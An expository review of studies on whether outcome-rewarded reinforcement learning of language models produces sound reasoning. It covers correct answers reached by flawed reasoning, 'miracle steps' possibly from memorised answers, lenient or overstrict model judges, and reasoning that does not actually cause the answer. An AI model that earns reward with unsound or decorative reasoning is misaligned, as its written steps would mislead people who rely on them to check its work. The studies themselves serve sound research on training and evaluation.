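In reinforcement learning with Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the bonus raised test accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and the models reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The smaller model was the better prover for both. Sampling rollouts to train the network that predicts the prover's advantages takes extra compute. These gains also can't be attributed to reduced noise alone, because the prover's advantages change the average update and the bonus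 encourages the model to explore promising steps it can't yet turn into a full solution.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a process reward should measure progress rather than mathematical correctness, because a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to discover an answer.

### More accurate credit for unsound steps

Better estimates can still improve the reasoning when an error is harmful. In the multiplication that reached 900 through two errors, VinePPO would give about −0.65 to the first error even though the rollout succeeded, so the model would need fewer examples to learn to avoid that error. It would also give about +0.90 to the second error, which cancels the first, and so reinforce that error sooner.

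## What experiments show about reasoning quality after outcome-rewarded training

Only inspecting the reasoning can show whether training makes sound steps more common. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made an early comparison of outcome and process supervision in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), treating final-answer errors and reasoning errors separately. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on outcomes alone needed fewer labels but often produced "flaky" reasoning, while process supervision greatly reduced errors in the steps.

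Palandye and colleagues compared outcome and process rewards by using GRPO to train a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. One version received the usual outcome reward. Another received a process reward equal to the share of its steps whose calculations matched the reference solution, with a penalty for running much longer than that solution. The outcome-reward version answered 53.75% of the test questions correctly, and the process-reward version answered 63.73%.

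Reasoning quality did not track accuracy. In a sample of 45 questions, the reasoning was logically well formed in 25 cases before training, 18 after outcome training and 10 after process training. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process supervision gives higher step validity. Training with a reward weighted 90% process and 10% outcome gave 27. With 45 questions, the drop from 25 to 18 could easily be chance. The drop to 10 is harder to attribute to chance, and may have happened because the process reward was based on matching numbers, not valid inferences, and produced long responses in which GPT-4o, the model that classified the errors, often found contradictions.

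Ding and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewarded the proportion of correct steps before the first error. Their model learned to skip uncertain steps. So a step-level reward doesn't automatically produce sound reasoning either, and a poor result for outcome rewards has to be compared with what a real alternative achieves.

### CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues wanted to test their theorem, which predicts that GRPO makes sound chains more common. They were also responding to a puzzling result about *Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K sampled responses has the correct answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models trained with outcome rewards beat their base models at K = 1, but the base models overtook them as K grew. One interpretation was that training adds no new reasoning ability and only makes the model quicker to produce solutions it could already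 find.

Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base models' successes were flawed positives. Their alternative, *CoT-Pass@K* (CoT stands for chain of thought), counts a response only if its answer is correct and a judge approves its reasoning. If G responses to a problem include C correct answers, of which D also have approved reasoning, then

Pass@K = 1 − (G − C choose K) / (G choose K)

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − D choose K) / (G choose K).

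For example, suppose a model writes ten responses, of which four have the correct final answer and only one of those four has sound reasoning. Pass@5 is 1 − 6/252, or about 98%, while CoT-Pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%.

The experiment compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after outcome-rewarded training with DAPO. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each chain three times, and the researchers reported results requiring one approval, a majority, or all three. On ordinary Pass@K, the base model caught up with the trained model, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead at every K up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, where every answer is a whole number up to 999. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended.

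The other three benchmarks gave much less support. On MATH-500 and AMC23, the base model already solved the problems within a few attempts, either because they were easy or because they were in its training data. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems and free-form answers, the trained model showed no improvement. The theorem covers only the training problems, so none of the benchmark results, including those on AIME, confirm or refute it.

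CoT-Pass@K at a large K is also a fairly narrow measure. It tests whether the model can reason soundly about a problem at all, but gives little information about how often it does. With K at a thousand, a problem counts as solved if one response has an approved chain, even if the other correct responses are all guesses.

#### Right answers from the base model

The paper's case studies show that the flawed positives were real. In one problem, the task was to find the distance from a point inside a tetrahedron to its faces, write it as m√n/p, and give m + n + p. The base model wrote a wrong volume formula and a determinant containing wrong distances. It evaluated neither, then gave the correct answer, 104.

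Another solution contains errors that cancel. Each corner of an octagon is randomly coloured red or blue, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue corner to a position that was originally red. This requires counting the colourings that allow such a rotation.

| Blue corners | Base model's count | Correct count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 |
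| 3 | 40 | 56 |
| 4 | 46 | 22 |
| Total | 115 | 115 |

The model subtracted 8, 16 and 24 colourings in the last three cases for invalid reasons, and the three errors add up to zero. This may be coincidence, or the model may have partly memorised the answer, but we can't tell which from the solution's text.

#### Changes during training

Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training to see when the reasoning changed. Their run reached about 44% accuracy on AIME 2024, short of the 50% that DAPO's developers had reported. On training problems, they tracked D/C, the share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning. They classed a problem as easy if the base model had solved it at least once in 64 attempts, and as hard otherwise.

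The average sound share (D/C) rose steadily for both groups, starting in the first few steps of training. This rise is the most direct evidence for their view, because it means that a correct answer has become a better sign of sound reasoning, not merely that correct answers have become more common. CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 also improved within 20 steps of 16 gradient updates each.

After 180 steps, the model answered most easy problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. This is roughly what the saturation argument predicts. On hard problems, accuracy rose faster than the share of correct answers with sound reasoning.

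### A flawed share that stayed near 30%

Ding and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity and found no such improvement. They used Qwen3-32B to judge reasoning on problems from DAPO's mathematics training set. Before outcome-rewarded training, 20–40% of the rollouts with correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B had flawed reasoning. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with outcome rewards, its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct-answer rollouts stayed at about 30%.

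The fixed-ratio argument predicts that the flawed share stays constant among responses that all receive the same reward. Sound reasoning can still become more common overall, because CoT-Pass@1 rises in proportion to accuracy when the flawed share is fixed.

In the same paper, Ding and colleagues sorted problems by how often a model solved them, as a stand-in for stages of learning. Flawed positives were most common on problems the model rarely solved and much less common on those it usually solved. But in the real training run, the share of flawed positives did not fall as accuracy rose, as this pattern would suggest it should.

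Newly solved problems may explain this. In an invented example, a model starts with 100 rollouts that reach the correct answer, all on easier problems, and 30 of them contain flawed reasoning. Later it has 200 correct rollouts on those problems, 40 of them flawed, and 100 on problems it could not solve before, 50 of them flawed. The flawed share on the easier problems has fallen from 30% to 20%, but the overall share is still 30% (90 of 300). The paper gives no breakdown that would test this explanation.

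#### Whether flawed positives hold learning back

In another trial, Ding and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to look for flawed positives during training and gave those it found the same negative reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first but ended well above that of the ordinary run. They conclude that flawed positives help a model while it can't yet solve a problem properly and hinder it afterwards.

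Their full method applies this idea by giving correct answers with sound reasoning a reward of +1, correct answers with flawed reasoning (flawed positives) 0, and wrong answers −1. The average reward is the share of sound rollouts minus the share of wrong ones. Flawed positives therefore have a positive advantage while wrong answers outnumber sound ones, and a negative advantage once sound ones outnumber wrong ones. Using a smaller trained judge, the method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%.

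The gain is decent evidence that something in the ordinary reward was limiting the model, but rewarding bad reasoning may not be the only cause. The penalty adds information from a second model, and the researchers' prompt for judging steps includes the reference answer. The penalty also creates differences in reward within groups where every answer is correct, so problems that had stopped contributing to training contribute again. Some of the improvement could come from that extra signal.

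### Six ways to be right for the wrong reason

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and an outcome reward for 200 steps, then collected four responses to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics checked the reasoning, leaving out five problems that were unusable or too difficult to judge. They found flawed reasoning in 152 of the 403 responses with correct answers, or 38%.

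The paper sorts the flaws into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct x = 1003 after several confused lines | 21 |
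| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Irrelevant errors | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

In one case, the outcome-trained model reached the right answer by coincidence. The task was to find the starting position of a point that had gone through the same transformation six times. The model mistook each of the transformation's three stages for a complete application, so it undid only two applications instead of six. Its answer was still correct because applying this transformation twice returns every point to where it was.

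Some types of flaw are much more serious than others. Failing to rule out x = 0 would lose marks in a proof, but many readers would accept it in a calculation. Not counting neglected preconditions and irrelevant errors as flaws would lower the flawed share from 38% to roughly 24%, if the classified cases are typical.

#### Miracle steps and remembered answers

A miracle step is a jump to the correct result with no valid derivation behind it, like the base model's 104 for the tetrahedron. To find out where such results come from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, while 64 different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include it 6.4% of the time.

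The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other flaws. The researchers think memorisation is a likely contributor, but acknowledge that the evidence is only a correlation. A model might also use a problem's wording to narrow down the plausible answers without having seen the problem before. In either case, the answer is partly available before the reasoning starts, and an outcome reward credits a correct answer whether or not the derivation leads to it.

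The study compares two trained models, not one model before and after training, so it shows how many flaws remained after outcome training but not whether the training made them more or less common. The second model received a *rubric reward*, for which a scoring model graded its whole solution against criteria written for that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged a larger set of responses and counted 175 miracle steps with the outcome reward and 50 with the rubric reward.

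The human labels are less encouraging. From the same number of attempts, the rubric-trained model produced 304 correct answers with sound reasoning, compared with 251 for the outcome-trained model. It also produced 153 correct answers with flawed reasoning, compared with 152. Rewarding the reasoning added sound solutions and changed the kinds of flaw, but did not reduce the number of flawed ones.

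Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models from September 2025 on 32 problems that their outcome-trained model had solved only with flawed reasoning. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude 4 Sonnet and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. The problems were chosen to provoke flaws, so these results don't estimate how often such models reason badly in general. The o4-mini figure may also be partly due to its very terse solutions.

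### Why the measurements differ

| Study | Model after outcome training | Judge | Problems | Flawed share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Training set | Falling, but still substantial |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-32B | Training set | About 30%, flat |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 15.5% |
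| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 10.9% |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B | GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | People | Four mathematics benchmarks | 38% |

The choice of model probably explains a good part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues and Ding and colleagues used the same collection of training problems, but their main results come from models of very different sizes. When Ding and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B, the base model Wen and colleagues had used, their own judge found flaws in only 11–16% of the correct AIME answers. That is much closer to the optimistic picture than 30% is. But it doesn't show that the share of correct answers with flaws fell during training, and the AIME problems were not the ones used for training.

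The kind of problem matters at least as much. The same 32-billion-parameter model had a flawed share of 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Guessing could account for much of this. The model scored 51%, about what it would score if it could solve 35% of the questions and answered the rest at random. In that case, about a third of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. The flawed share varies just as widely within mathematics. In the human labels from Mang and colleagues, it was 14% on MATH-500, 41% on AIME, 45% on AMC and 53% on OlympiadBench, with both of their models combined.

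The studies also differ in how strictly they judge reasoning, so no two measure quite the same thing. Ding and colleagues prompted their judge to find the earliest paragraph that contains an error, which could count a mistake that the model later corrects. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to excuse corrected mistakes but penalise gaps in rigour. Wen and colleagues asked their judge whether the solution as a whole was sound and complete.

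#### How reliable the judges are

Two of the teams tested their judges on solutions with correct answers and known flaws. Ding and colleagues built their test from ProcessBench, and Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with their annotators' verdicts.

| Judge | Flawed solutions it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 98% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91% | 85% |
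| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 76% |

These judges tend to be too strict. Ding and colleagues found that many models flagged trivial matters such as unsimplified fractions. Gemini flagged 388 of 859 correct answers (45%), while the annotators found flaws in 304 (35%), so a study that relied on Gemini alone would have overstated the share of flawed answers by about ten percentage points. Qwen3-32B's false alarms and missed flaws nearly cancel out. If its error rates on the test carried over to training, a measured flawed share of 30% would mean a true share of about 28%.

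The judge that Wen and colleagues used has the opposite weakness and often misses errors in reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, damaged 720 correct solutions by two Qwen3.5 models in controlled ways. One edit replaced a number in the middle of the reasoning with a slightly different one. Another deleted the last quarter of the reasoning but kept the final answer. The original judge approved 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of those with a wrong number. Two larger judges approved both sets at the same rate, 93% for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 98% for Qwen3.6. Deleting the last quarter also had little effect on approval rates.

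The larger judges did detect changes to the final answer, rejecting most solutions in which only the answer had been edited. They accepted wrong answers more often when the reasoning had been altered to match. The original judge accepted most wrong answers as well. Taşaltı and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues (2026), in which leading models rated as flawless up to half of a set of solutions with correct answers but invalid reasoning.

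The planted errors only approximate natural ones. If the later steps still use the correct value, changing one number in a very long response is more like a typo than a bad inference, and the last quarter of such a response may be mostly checking. A lenient judge could reasonably accept some of these errors. But a judge that approves damaged and undamaged reasoning at the same rate is not checking as carefully as CoT-Pass@K requires.

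Asking the judge three times doesn't solve the problem of wrongly approved chains, because a model that misses an error due to a consistent blind spot will usually miss it again. Wen and colleagues argue that if a judge wrongly approves a chain with probability f, it will do so three times in a row with probability f³, but that holds only if the attempts are independent.

The effect on their main finding is hard to judge. Their judge rejected many solutions from Qwen2.5 models, so it evidently detects some flaws, and the tetrahedron solution has a gap that any reader would see. But outcome training often makes responses longer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and the judge could approve fuller explanations more often even if they contain just as many invalid steps. The share of solutions judged sound may therefore have risen partly because the solutions look more complete. Human labels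 for solutions from the start and end of one training run would show whether the reasoning improved or the solutions only looked more complete.

Taşaltı and colleagues also applied the measure to newer models. The gap between Pass@K and CoT-Pass@K averaged 19.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 models and 4.1 for the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 generation. The smaller gap may mean that correct answers from newer models nearly always rest on sound reasoning, but a judge that misses planted errors would produce a small gap even if the reasoning were flawed. The study also compared different generations of models rather than one model before and after outcome training.

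### When the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

When judges rate the validity of written reasoning, they treat it as a derivation that produced the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues use two measures to test whether the reasoning did produce the answer and whether a reader could work out the answer from it.

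*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) cuts the reasoning off early and makes the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer when it has only the first k of T reasoning tokens, and p_T its probability with all of them. Then

CIR = the average over k of JS(p_k, p_T),

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has just two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token onwards, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, the divergence is about 0.53 bits in the first half and zero in the second, so CIR is about 0.27.

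*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) compares the answers that another model, GPT-4o-mini, reaches from the reasoning with and without the question. The stated answer is removed from the reasoning first. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. Low values mean that the reasoning is too vague to follow without the question.

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, using 20,000 examples per task. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. After training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning the model's answer was more or less fixed before it began to reason. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

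#### Why such reasoning earns no credit

The derivation of the average gradient shows why outcome rewards don't repair this. Suppose a model's chance of solving a puzzle stays at 40% from when it first reads the puzzle through its last line of reasoning. The step value is flat, so every reasoning step has an advantage of zero. The reward minus the starting value is +0.6 after a success and −0.4 after a failure, and by line (4) all of it is credited to the final answer. GRPO still applies that number to the whole response, but the reasoning steps' contribution to the gradient averages to zero.

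Under these conditions, the reward reinforces sound reasoning, flawed reasoning and filler equally on average. Other influences, including sampling noise, the length rule and updates from other examples, then determine what the model writes. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on the number puzzle futoshiki ended up writing only "reasoning process here" as its reasoning, a phrase copied from the instructions in its prompt.

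A second set of training runs supports this account. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer immediately, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this worked better than training with reasoning by about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning was 18 points better. The model apparently had not needed written reasoning to learn the first group of tasks.

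Harder problems require more reasoning. On the most difficult level of the MATH dataset, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so the 50-point threshold from the puzzles is not a general rule. Model size also seems to matter, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks, while a 7-billion-parameter model more often ended with reasoning that a reader could follow.

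The model's starting point also made a large difference. Yu and colleagues took eight of the tasks with scores near zero and first fine-tuned the model on 64 worked explanations from a stronger model, without supervising the final answers. After the same outcome training as before, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Once the model's answer depends on its reasoning, step values are no longer flat, so the outcome reward can credit some steps more than others.

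Yu and colleagues also found that adding either measure to the reward raised both, with little effect on accuracy. *CRoS* (2026), however, reports that rewards of this kind, when based on existing tests that disturb the reasoning, can lead to less informative reasoning and less self-correction. It argues that these tests also change other things that affect the answer, and proposes shuffling the order of the steps instead, which leaves each step's content intact.

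Neither CIR nor SR measures soundness. The multiplication that reaches 900 through 740 and 160 could score well on both, because the answer depends on the two false lines and any reader who adds them gets the same result. A flawless proof has a CIR of zero if the model had already computed the answer before writing it. A fall in these measures on 19 or 17 of the tasks therefore doesn't mean that invalid steps became more common on those tasks. For the tasks that ended near zero, checking the written steps would reveal little about how the model got its answer.
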